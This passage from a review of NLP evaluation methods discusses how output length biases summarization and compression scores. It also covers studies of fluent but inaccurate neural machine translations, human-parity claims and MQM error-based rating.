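| Original | McDonald | 68.5 | 3.50 | 3.17 |
| Matched rates | Clarke and Lapata | 64.1 | 3.83 | 3.66 |
| Matched rates | McDonald | 64.2 | 3.94 | 3.87 |

In the original evaluation, Clarke and Lapata's system outscored McDonald's by 0.26 points for meaning and 0.36 for grammar. At matched compression rates, it scored 0.11 and 0.21 points lower. These new differences were not statistically significant, so they don't show that McDonald's system is better, but they do leave the original lead in doubt.

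Length probably cannot explain the whole reversal. The original rates differed by about 10 percentage points, which the researchers estimated could change scores by up to 0.2 points. Both original leads were larger than that, so length alone should have narrowed the gap without reversing it. The two evaluations also used different judges, and the second group was more generous. It gave McDonald's system 0.44 points more for meaning and 0.70 more for grammar, although the system's sentences were slightly shorter this time. With only 100 sentences, chance may also have contributed.

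Napoles and colleagues proposed a rule for claiming that system A beats system B. One of two conditions must hold:

1. A and B have the same compression rate, and A scores higher.
2. A produces shorter output than B and scores at least as well.

If A scores higher but is also longer, the rule does not establish which system is better. The researchers then have to run one of the systems again at the other's rate, or publish scores for several rates so that others can find a fair match. The second condition assumes that readers prefer the shorter text when quality is equal, which is reasonable in a field that aims to shorten text. It also needs enough data, because two systems can appear to score equally well when a study is too small to tell them apart.

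### Neural summarizers without a target length

In the following years, most summarization researchers stopped fixing the length of summaries and let their systems produce summaries of any length. Sun and colleagues trace this change to a neural system from 2015. A neural summarizer learns from thousands of example summaries, including how long they typically are. Puzikov (2021), in *Evaluation Discrepancy Discovery*, noticed the same effect in sentence compression, where nearly all systems trained on one dataset had compression rates of about 40. He argued that the rate depended more on the dataset than on the system.

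There were good reasons to drop the fixed limits. Earlier studies had found that people want different lengths for different kinds of information, and that summaries of variable length helped readers more in practical tasks. But researchers went on ranking systems by ROUGE, which depends on length. (Some later work restored a range, such as the 24 to 48 tokens allowed in one dataset for learning from human feedback.)

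Before 2015, researchers usually reported ROUGE recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. Recall can only rise as a summary gets longer, which did no harm while every summary had the same limit. In 2016 a group working on neural summarization proposed F1 instead. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference. For single words it works out as:

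F1 = 2m / (s + r)

Here m is the number of matching words, s the length of the summary and r the length of the reference. Extra words raise s, so padding should lower the score. Other researchers adopted F1 without further discussion.

Suppose the reference has 60 words. A 30-word summary that matches 15 of them has an F1 of 0.33. A 60-word version that matches 25 has an F1 of 0.42, and a 150-word version that matches 40 has an F1 of 0.38. So F1 penalises very long summaries, but a short summary can raise its score by adding sentences.

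Sun and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They ran four summarizers, one of which picked sentences at random, at different lengths on the CNN/Daily Mail collection of news articles, the test set for most neural systems. As the summaries got longer, F1 rose steeply and then slowly declined for all four, and none gained by going beyond 100 words. Most published systems wrote fewer than 100 words, so a system could score higher just by writing more. Randomly chosen sentences scored 0.245 at an average of 43 words and 0.296 at 85 words, a gain of five points on ROUGE's usual scale of 0 to 100. Newer metrics that compare meanings instead of counting words showed a similar rise up to about 100 words.

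Their solution was to divide a system's F1 by the F1 of randomly chosen sentences with the same average length. A score of 1.40 means that the system does 40% better than chance at that length. They rescored 16 systems, including these:

| System | Average words | F1 | F1 of random sentences | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences, then compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
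| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
| Extracted sentences | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |

The simple baseline that copies an article's first three sentences had beaten many neural systems on F1, but its summaries were also the longest of the 16 systems. After normalization for length, it fell from fourth place to eleventh, behind the pointer-generator, a neural system that can copy words from the article. Compression had seemed to hurt the system that shortened its extracted sentences, lowering its F1 from 0.409 to 0.362, but that system ranked third after normalization. The bottom-up system did well by either measure, so its advantage did not come from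 length.

However, normalization may correct too much. The two TextRank rows differ only in their word limit. The longer version has the higher plain F1, and the shorter one has the higher normalized score. TextRank may choose its first sentences better than its later ones, in which case the shorter version should score higher. But Sun and colleagues note that it is generally easier to beat random sentences by a wide margin when summaries are short. A team could therefore raise its normalized score by shortening its summaries, just as it could raise its F1 by lengthening them.

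### Length in human ratings

Sun and colleagues then ran a small study to test whether human ratings have the same problem. Mechanical Turk workers rated six systems' summaries of 60 news articles, answering six questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the systems, the rating for informativeness, or how well a summary captured the article's key points, had a correlation of 0.96 with summary length.

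The researchers had added two questions, about efficiency and unnecessary content, that they expected to favour short summaries. Longer summaries tended to get better ratings on these questions too, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.64, although neither is significant with only six systems.

A second test used a single summarization method, which took the opening sentences of each article and cut them off at four different length limits. Workers rated these summaries and were allowed to assume that a reference summary contained all the key points.

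| Word limit | Average words | Informativeness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.0 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53.4 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75.1 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 92.5 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Informativeness rose by more than a point, although the method of choosing sentences stayed the same. The workers were right to rate longer extracts higher, because they do contain more of the key points. But if these had been four competing systems, a researcher would have concluded that the last was the best at summarizing. The efficiency ratings, where a higher score means a less wordy summary, show no clear pattern, so they only weakly support the paper's conclusion that people prefer shorter summaries when they judge wordiness.

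Sun and colleagues proposed normalizing human ratings too, and tried it by dividing each system's ratings by the informativeness of opening sentences of the same length. This almost exactly reversed the informativeness ranking. The system with the shortest summaries, at 31 words, rose from last to first, and the article's first three sentences fell from first to fifth.

These normalized ratings are hard to trust. The first three sentences are opening sentences, so dividing their rating by that of opening sentences of the same length should give about 1. It gave 0.67 because the workers in the second test had a different task and gave higher scores. The raw ratings of the six systems were also close together, between 2.96 and 3.36, so dividing them by a number that grows with length would almost certainly rank the shortest summaries first. It would be sounder to have the same workers rate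 the systems and the opening sentences in one task. Later researchers instead built a length adjustment into a human score that counts individual facts.

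## Neural machine translation and fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, 2016 onwards

In 2016 Google, Systran and other providers began to replace their statistical translation systems with neural ones. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (2017) compared the two kinds of system in nine language directions and found that neural output was more fluent and had more accurate word order. But neural output was fluent even when its meaning was wrong, so ranking systems by a single score was riskier than it had been in 2007.

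### How the source can lose its hold on the translation

A typical statistical translation system looks up short stretches of the source sentence in a table of known translations. A separate language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is in the target language, helps choose and order the translated pieces. If a word is missing from the table, the system usually copies it into the output untranslated.

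In a neural system, an encoder turns the whole source sentence into numbers, and a decoder produces the translation one word at a time. The decoder chooses each word based on the encoded source and the words it has already produced. It has learned from millions of training sentences which words tend to follow which in, say, English. If the source sentence is unlike anything in the training data, the decoder can still use these patterns to produce an English sentence, but that sentence may have little to do with the source.

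Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a neural and a statistical German-to-English system on each of five kinds of text, and another pair on all five combined, then tested every system on each kind. Neural and statistical systems did about equally well when the training and test texts were of the same kind, but the neural systems were nearly always worse on other kinds. The neural system trained on medical documents had a BLEU score of 3.9 out of 100 on legal texts, compared with 10.2 for its statistical counterpart.

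The systems translated a line from a film subtitle, *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), as follows:

| Training texts | Neural system | Statistical system |
|---|---|---|
| All five collections | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medicine | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
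| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |

The statistical output "Schaue by dich around" is obviously a failed translation, but a reader can't tell from the neural output "Take heed of your own souls" alone that its meaning is wrong. Koehn and Knowles were particularly concerned about this problem for people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text. Not every output fit this pattern, though. The neural system trained on legal texts produced gibberish, and the statistical system trained on the Koran produced a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

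Too little training data has a similar effect. Koehn and Knowles trained English-to-Spanish systems on 385.7 million English words and on ever smaller fractions of that data. With 1/1024 of the data, the neural system translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" as a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. It scored 1.6 BLEU, against 16.4 for the statistical system. The neural system was slightly ahead with 1/16 of the data and led by 31.1 to 28.4 with all of it.

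Koehn and Knowles call the neural translations "respectable" from 1/64 of the data onwards, but at 1/64 the headline still began *Estrategia siria* ("Syrian strategy"). This translation is arguably more dangerous than the one about self-determination, because the rest of the headline is right and a reader has little reason to doubt one adjective.

Even a well-trained neural system can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning when the source contains a rare word. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a statistical system that had the same BLEU score on German news. The neural system correctly translated more of the words that had never appeared in the training data, 60.1% compared with 53.2%. One such word was *einkesselte*, which describes police closing in on someone. The statistical system left the word in German and wrote "police einkesselte him", while the neural system wrote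 the fluent but wrong "police stabbed him". The neural system also left out more of the source, an estimated 3,769 of 64,379 words, compared with 2,274 for the statistical system.

### Professional translators' ratings

Professional translators who can read the source should be best able to separate fluency from adequacy. In *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators*, Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues (2017) asked two or three of them per language to score translations of 1,000 sentences from online courses for fluency and adequacy, each on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate task, three or four translators per language saw the phrase-based and neural translations of 100 sentences side by side and picked the one they preferred.

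| English into | Fluency: statistical | Fluency: neural | Adequacy: statistical | Adequacy: neural | Neural preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.60 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 2.79 | 80% |
| Greek | 2.86 | 3.08 | 3.44 | 3.46 | 57% |
| Portuguese | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 62% |
| Russian | 2.70 | 3.08 | 2.98 | 3.12 | 63% |

Averaged over the four languages, the neural systems gained 0.26 points in fluency and 0.04 in adequacy. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only fluency rose in every language.

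In German, the neural system scored slightly lower for adequacy but won 80% of the pairwise comparisons, so the result depended heavily on the question translators were asked. When picking the better version, they may have been rewarding good German. They may also have found the neural output more accurate, because translators marked fewer mistranslations in it (323 against 401). In Greek, they marked slightly more mistranslations, omissions and additions in the neural output, but gave both systems about the same adequacy score. These figures are too inconsistent to establish fluency bias in either language.

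One Greek example resembles the medicine leaflet. The English source was a question about what happens if a resident or student wants to opt out of doing abortions. The neural system produced a grammatical Greek question about someone who wants to *opt to do* them. The statistical system's translation kept the meaning of "opt out", but its verb did not agree with its subject.

Reviewers did not always prefer neural systems, despite their greater fluency. In *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?*, Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues also describe a test on English patents translated into Chinese, in which two reviewers preferred the statistical system 54% of the time and the neural one 39%. The reviewers put faulty sentence structure at 35% for the statistical system and 10% for the neural one, and omissions at 8% and 37%. The neural system therefore had fewer errors that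 are visible in the translation itself and more that a reader can find only by checking the source. However, the statistical system had an advantage in the comparison because it was a mature commercial product, while the neural one was a first version.

### Errors that post-editors may miss

Many translators now work by post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. An error that is hard to notice can then be published under the translator's name.

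The translators in the online-course study post-edited every sentence to a publishable standard before they rated it. They left 187 of the 1,000 German neural translations unchanged, compared with 60 of the statistical ones. The neural output took a third fewer keystrokes per sentence (3.9 instead of 5.8) but less than 3% less time (72.8 seconds instead of 74.8). In Russian, the translators typed slightly less for the neural output but took a second longer. They said that neural errors were harder to identify, whereas they quickly spotted the bad word order and clumsy phrasing of the statistical output. Castilho and colleagues suggest that the neural sentences that did need editing took more thought.

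They also warn that translators could keep a wrong word because it seems plausible. For instance, the neural system translated "figures" in "several famous figures" with a Greek word that looks similar but is wrong in that context.

This evidence is indirect. The study measured time and keystrokes, not the errors that remained after editing, and a sentence left unchanged may be correct or may contain an error the translator missed. The same translators marked 189 German neural sentences as free of errors, almost exactly the number they had left unchanged, but they did so shortly after editing and may well have missed the same errors again. Having a second translator check the edited text against the source would measure the remaining errors better.

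### How often translations mislead

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) looked for misleading translations in the output of the 2016 WMT contest, which crowdworkers had scored for fluency and adequacy. Of 43,911 segments, most of them single sentences, 434 (0.99%) were misleading. If such translations occurred at random, about a quarter of 30-sentence articles would contain at least one.

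The count depends on the crowdworkers' adequacy scores, which is a weakness. If some workers took a mistranslation to be accurate because its English was good, they gave it a decent adequacy score, and it was left out of the 434.

Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, counted automatically instead. Their program labels a translation as misleading if it passes a test of fluency and fails a test of meaning:

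1. For fluency, a language model estimates how likely each word is after the words before it. The translation passes if it scores above a threshold that 90% of human translations reach.
2. For meaning, the program compares the translation with a human reference, using both BLEU and a measure of how similar the words are in meaning. The translation fails if both scores are as low as those of two unrelated sentences.

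The researchers set the second threshold using randomly paired human translations. They avoided human adequacy scores because clumsy English might have caused some of the low scores.

They applied the program to 36 systems that translated talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. Each language had three neural and three statistical systems, trained on general text, on talks, or on both. The neural system had the higher BLEU score in all 18 matched pairs, but neural systems consistently produced a larger share of misleading translations. Extra training on talks reduced that share.

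The highest rate, from the Chinese neural system trained on general text, was still below 2%. In one example, from a talk about crows, the Chinese sentence says that crow parents also teach their children such skills, but the system translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". The statistical system trained on the same text produced "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?", which is clumsy but mostly right.

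Martindale and colleagues believe that the true rates are lower than their figures, because the fluency test is lenient. On data with human scores, only 61% of the translations that passed it were fluent. But the test of meaning has the opposite effect, because it catches only translations that are about as far from the reference as a random sentence. It would probably accept "Take the tablets before meals" when the reference is "Do not take the tablets before eating", because the two share most of their words. The rate of below 2% therefore covers translations that have lost nearly all connection with the source, but not errors such as reversed instructions.

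### Readers' trust after a misleading translation

Most people who read machine translations cannot check them the way Castilho's translators could. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), part of the dispute over whether machine translation had reached human quality, reports that non-experts are worse than experts at telling machine translations from human ones.

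In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Martindale and Carpuat cite this case as a reason to study how much readers trust a translation system and what changes that trust.

They recruited American adults through a survey company and told them nothing about which translations were good. Each participant read five machine translations of news passages in sequence, all apparently from one system. The researchers had in fact taken them from several systems in the 2016 WMT contest. The first three and the last were good translations and the same for everyone. The fourth depended on the participant's group:

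- The control group (29 people) read another good translation.
- The disfluent group (32 people) read one in poor English.
- The misleading group (28 people) read one in good English with the wrong meaning.

All three versions of the fourth translation came from the same source passage, so a difference between the groups could not be due to the topic. For each passage, participants first saw only the machine translation. They rated their trust in that translation and in the system, and chose between two opposite summaries of what they had read. They then saw a human translation and gave both ratings again.

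The analysis covers only people who had understood the good translations. In the misleading group, the summary of the fourth passage that counted as correct was the one that matched the machine's wrong meaning, so everyone in that group had been misled by the time the human translation appeared.

Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most, because in an earlier experiment on face recognition, people had lost more trust in a computer's suggestion if they had accepted it before learning that it was wrong. Instead, average trust in the system fell significantly after the disfluent translation, from 3.50 to 2.31, and recovered as soon as participants read the good fifth translation. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.18).

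Seeing the human translation did not lower readers' trust in the misleading translation itself either. Their trust averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards, a difference well within what chance could produce.

This pilot study had several weaknesses. It used only one example of each kind of error, so a different misleading passage might have alarmed readers more. Participants had nothing at stake. Nobody checked whether they had understood the human translation, and some may not have realised that it contradicted what they had just read. The groups were also small. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the average change in trust after the misleading translation anywhere from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 0.4. A modest loss of trust is possible, but a loss as large as the disfluent group's 1.19 is unlikely.

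A further problem is that the disfluent passage also had fairly low adequacy. Half the people who answered every other comprehension question correctly got the one about this passage wrong. Participants may have lost trust in the passage because they could not understand it, which is reasonable, rather than because they disliked bad English.

### What an adequacy score measures

WMT relied on adequacy scores alone because they correlated closely with fluency scores. Martindale and Carpuat also questioned this practice. The pilot suggested to them that fluency might be influential enough to overshadow adequacy. In that case, they wrote, the single score should perhaps be treated as a measure of overall quality.

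The pilot supports this only indirectly. Its participants rated how much they trusted a translation, while WMT judges rate how much of the meaning it conveys, and many of those judges are researchers with experience of the task. But the participants also saw a human translation, as WMT judges commonly do, and still did not trust a translation less when it contradicted the human one. Showing raters a reference may not be enough unless they also have to compare the two texts point by point.

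If the suggestion is right, a rise in WMT's adequacy scores after 2017 could partly reflect more fluent English. The scores could still be useful for ranking systems, but they would be a poor measure of how often a system's translations mislead readers.

### Museum visitors and imperfect translations

Xiao and colleagues ran an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., where 452 visitors used translations to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building and find a lost item.

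Visitors saw four short messages, each in Spanish with an English translation. For each one they judged whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. They then picked which of two pictures matched the place in the message, rated their confidence, and learned whether they had picked the right picture. The first and last translations were correct. The second and third contained errors, and each visitor met only one of three kinds:

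- a fluency error that did not affect the choice of picture
- an adequacy error that did not affect it
- an adequacy error that pointed to the wrong picture

In one message the woman says *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas*, meaning she stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed handwritten notes stuck to a wall.

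What visitors noticed depended on how much Spanish they knew:

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Errors they noticed | Picked the wrong picture more often after a misleading translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | All three kinds | No |
| Some | 353 | Fluency errors only | Yes |
| None | 63 | None | Yes |

The middle group is the most informative because it is by far the largest. Its members noticed awkward English but missed wrong meanings, even though they could see the Spanish and knew some of it. Fluency was a poor guide for them because the fluency errors were harmless in this task and some fluent translations led them to choose the wrong picture.

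The results for the other two groups are less certain. With 63 people spread over three conditions, the study could easily have missed that visitors without Spanish do notice bad English. English speakers had noticed these fluency errors when the researchers tested the materials beforehand. Perhaps visitors who saw odd English beside a language they could not read assumed that the original was odd too. The 36 fluent Spanish readers were too few to show that misleading translations did them no harm.

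Visitors' confidence did not depend on the kind of error, and they were about as sure of their choice after a misleading translation as after a correct one. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident overall. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language often rely on a flawed translation because they cannot assess it, not because they believe it is correct. Visitors who had lost points to misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but comparing them did not make visitors with little Spanish accurate.

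Afterwards, visitors rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to use the system again. The average was 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after fluency errors. Both lower figures differed significantly from 3.00 but not from each other.

These differences are small, but they may help explain the 2018 pilot. Wrong meanings put visitors off the system only when they led to a wrong choice, which the visitors discovered at once. Participants in the pilot had only a second translation to read, and nothing happened to them if they had misunderstood the first. Readers can see bad English immediately, without such feedback.

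Xiao and colleagues caution against generalising from museum visitors who volunteered for a study, since they may scrutinise translations more carefully than most users. The researchers also had to construct the errors, and their categories overlap in places. One "fluency" error turns a string instrument into a "bristle instrument", which also changes the meaning.

### Help for readers who cannot check the source

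*Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that many users already try to check translations by translating them back. If someone translates "Take the tablets before meals" back into German, the result should lack the word *nicht* that appears in the original, and they can spot the difference without knowing any German. But the second translation can introduce its own error or happen to correct the error in the first, and researchers disagree about how sound the method is. In a 2010 study that the paper cites, hiding doubtful translations made users uncomfortable, and they preferred a warning.

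Another approach is to automatically answer the same questions from the source and from the translation, then show the user where the answers differ. Xiao and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which such feedback helped people decide whether a translation was safe to share. They add that nobody yet knows whether it also helps people draw the right conclusions from a flawed translation, a task on which the visitors in their own study made mistakes.

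## Claims that machines translate as well as people, and the return to expert error marking, 2018 onwards

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their neural system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Other researchers soon questioned how Microsoft had collected its ratings. The dispute helped bring professional translators back into evaluation, this time to mark individual errors.

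### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) counted a machine as having reached human parity if its scores on a test set did not differ significantly from those of human translations. This standard is easier to meet than true equality, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference.

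The raters were bilingual crowdworkers. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and used the 100-point scale of direct assessment to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. They did not see a reference translation, because earlier data had shown that raters score more strictly when they have one. The table combines three rounds that used the same sample of sentences, with fifteen raters in each round.

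| Translation | Average score (0 to 100) | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| Combo-6, a Microsoft research system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation, made from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google Translate output, corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Sogou, the best system of the 2017 contest | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| Original human reference from the contest | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Microsoft's online service | 56.0 | −0.398 |
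| Google's online service | 54.1 | −0.468 |

Hassan and colleagues claimed parity because the difference between Combo-6 and the new human translation was not significant. The table also includes the contest's own reference, a human translation known to contain errors, which scored about seven points lower. Whether a machine matches "human quality" therefore depends a great deal on which human translation it is compared with.

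The researchers also ran one round on each of three other samples, and the new human translation scored higher than Combo-6 in all three. It led in five of the six rounds overall. None of these leads was significant, but each round had only about 610 scores per system. By a rough calculation, the standardized averages needed to differ by about 0.11 to be significant, and on one sample the human translation led by 0.10. In 2020, Yvette Graham and colleagues took up the problem of statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting a real difference.

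Hassan and colleagues did not claim that their system was free of errors or that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text. When they checked 500 of Combo-6's sentences, they found incorrect words in 7.6%, bad grammar in 6.3% and missing words in 5.5%.

### Single sentences and whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that raters had missed some errors because they saw each sentence on its own. They had professional translators, with an average of 13.7 years of experience, compare Combo-6 with the same new human translation.

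The translators compared two translations at a time and could call a tie. Four saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Four others saw only the two translations and chose the better English. Each translator judged 55 articles and 120 single sentences, some of which contained a scrambled translation to catch careless work.

| Question | What the translators saw | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share, without ties | p |
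|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% | 0.244 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% | below 0.05 |
| Better English | Single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% | below 0.01 |
| Better English | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% | below 0.001 |

On single sentences, even professionals showed no significant preference on meaning, which agrees with Microsoft's result. They preferred the human translation only when they read whole articles. In one article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Some of these names might pass in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article can see that they don't match. Combo-6 translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent.

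The study was small. Läubli and colleagues had to discard the single-sentence judgments of four translators who had also read the articles those sentences came from, which left two translators for each question. Agreement between translators was low (kappa between 0.13 and 0.32). The shift from 46% to 58% on meaning is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the shift from 62% to 69% on English could easily be due to chance.

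These results also make fluency bias an unlikely explanation for Microsoft's claim. The translators thought the human version was better English even when they judged single sentences, so if smooth English had raised the crowdworkers' accuracy scores, it should have helped the human translation. Läubli and colleagues suggest a different bias, toward literal translations. Machine translations tend to be more literal, and most of the translators who judged meaning were native Chinese speakers, who may have been more comfortable with English that followed the Chinese closely.

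### Where the test sentences came from

Contest organisers commonly used the same test set for both translation directions, so some of the "Chinese" articles in Microsoft's test were originally in English. People had translated them into Chinese, and the systems translated them back. This is probably easier than translating an article first written in Chinese, since translators often write more plainly and stay close to the wording of their source. Läubli and colleagues used only the 123 articles that Chinese journalists had written.

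In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Antonio Toral and colleagues found that experts are better at telling human from machine translations. This seems to conflict with the tie on single sentences in the Zurich study, but both results can be true if expertise helps most when the expert can see the surrounding text.

The 2019 contest led to new claims that machines translated as well as people, or even better. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) argued that poor evaluation practice had again produced misleading results.

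### How MQM works

A rater who gives a translation 70 out of 100 does not say what was wrong with it. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two EU-funded projects between 2012 and 2018, makes the rater point to each error. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for machine translation research at Google. Their raters follow these steps:

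1. Read the source and the translation in the context of the whole document.
2. Highlight each error in the translation, up to the five most severe per segment (usually a sentence).
3. Give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale (the local format of names, dates and currencies).
4. Give each error a severity. Major errors are actual errors of translation or grammar, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral ones are matters of taste.

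A major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a neutral error adds none. Minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points. The segment's final score is the average over its raters, and a lower score is better.

A rater might score the two translations of the medicine leaflet like this:

| Translation | Error | Category | Severity | Points |
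|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the tablets before meals." | "not" is missing | Accuracy: omission | Major | 5 |
| "Please to not take tablets before the eating." | "to not take" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| | "tablets" lacks "the" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| | "the eating" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |

The fluent translation gets 5 points and the clumsy one 3, so the clumsy translation wins, which the old adequacy scale could not guarantee.

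The order still depends on the rater's choices. "Please to not take" is a grammatical error, so a strict rater could call it major, and the clumsy translation would then lose by 7 points to 5. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, raters labelled only 18% of grammar errors as major, compared with 72% of mistranslations.

The order also depends on the weights. If a major error counted for only 1 point, the fluent leaflet would win, with 1 penalty point against 3. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. They did not base the choice on measurements of how much each kind of error harms readers. They also left out the "critical" severity that many versions of MQM include, because raters would have to guess how the translation would be used. A reversed medical instruction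 therefore gets no larger a penalty than any other mistranslation rated major.

MQM does not fully prevent fluency bias, because a rater has to notice that "not" is missing before marking it. If one of three raters overlooks it, the fluent leaflet's average penalty falls to 3.3. If two do, it falls to 1.7 and the leaflet scores better than the clumsy version. But a rater who notices the error has to mark it, however good the English is.

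Length also affects MQM scores, but in the opposite direction from most summary ratings. Longer segments have room for more errors, and the scheme does not divide scores by length. Freitag and colleagues added the limit of five errors per segment to temper this effect.

### How professionals changed the 2020 rankings

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to the 2020 WMT contest, using 1,418 English segments translated into German and 2,000 Chinese segments translated into English. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors in ten sets of translations, two or three of which were produced by people. Three of the six rated each segment.

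For comparison, the researchers also collected scores on a simple scale from 0 to 6, once from crowdworkers and once from a separate group of six professionals. They already had the contest's own ratings. For Chinese to English, those came from crowdworkers who compared each translation with a reference instead of the source. These are some of the results for Chinese to English:

| Translation | Contest rank (of 9) | Crowdworkers (0 to 6) | Professionals (0 to 6) | MQM (lower is better) |
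|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not ranked | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| DiDi | 2 | 4.91 | 3.95 | 5.48 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B | 5 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The contest had ranked a human translation last, behind eight machines, but both groups of professionals ranked it ahead of every machine. Across all the systems, the contest's ranking correlated negatively with the MQM ranking.

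Most of this change seems to have come from using professionals rather than from marking errors. Professionals who only gave scores from 0 to 6 produced almost the same system ranking as MQM, while crowdworkers with the same scale and display did not. The comparison is imperfect because each segment had three professional scores but only one from a crowdworker. Error marking matters more for individual sentences, where the two groups of professionals agreed much less (a correlation of about 0.5). Freitag and colleagues conclude that simple scores from professionals are good enough to rank systems in a contest, but that researchers will need MQM as machines get closer to human quality.

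Professional error marking is also noisy. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM raters of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. This is better than with simpler scales but far from perfect. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking requires 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

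### What the errors show about fluency

MQM assigns each error a category, so it shows how much of the gap between people and machines came from accuracy errors and how much from fluency errors. The table gives the average points per segment.

| Kind of error | Chinese to English: people | Chinese to English: machines | English to German: people | English to German: machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
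| Accuracy | 2.44 | 3.75 | 0.46 | 1.49 |
| Fluency | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Other | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Total | 3.53 | 5.33 | 0.83 | 2.41 |

In Chinese to English, accuracy errors accounted for 72% of the difference between human and machine translations, and fluency errors for only 3%. In English to German, they accounted for 66% and 11%. Ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by the full score. By 2020, a rater who judged these translations mainly by fluency would have missed most of the difference between the machines and professional translators.

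The scoring scheme exaggerates this pattern, because raters seldom call a fluency error major. In English to German, fluency errors made up 34% of all errors but only 13% of the machines' penalty points. MQM also counts only errors, and a sentence with no errors can still be worse English than another. This may be why Läubli's translators clearly preferred the human English while the MQM fluency scores for the same language pair hardly differ, though the systems and texts were also different. Raters also disagreed more about fluency than about accuracy. In Chinese to English, the strictest rater took off more than three times as many points for fluency as the most lenient one, although both had rated a similar mix of segments. For accuracy, the strictest rater took off less than twice as many.

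The contest's raters may have favored literal wording over fluency. For English to German, Freitag and colleagues included a human translation that linguists had paraphrased, with different words and sentence structures. It ranked third under MQM, behind only the two other human translations, but last in the contest. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers' preference for literal translations, which are easier to check. However, the contest's raters for this language pair were researchers and translators, and crowdworkers using the 0-to-6 scale ranked the paraphrase fifth. The preference may therefore not be limited to crowdworkers, and it can lower the rankings of fluent translations.

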